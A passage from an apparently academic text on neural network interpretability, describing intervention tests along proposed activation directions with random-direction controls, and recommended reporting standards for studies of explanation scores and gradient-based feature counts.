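Finally, a study should intervene along each proposed direction. If v is the centre of one cluster, a small step εv should change the activation by about εg · v in every context. For two orthogonal directions with separate detectors, a small step along the narrow feature's direction should raise the activation in that feature's contexts and have almost no effect in the others. Steps of the same length in random directions provide a control. A step about as large as the natural variation between contexts may have an effect even where the small step did not, because it can switch on a detector that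 was off. In the dog-and-violin example, this would be like adding a violin to a picture of a dog.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every study of explanation scores report its corpus, how it selected examples, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the explanations and at least one measure of stability. For a gradient count, the explaining model is irrelevant, but readers need to know the input site, the frozen components, the scaling and treatment of signs, and the settings for clustering or rank.
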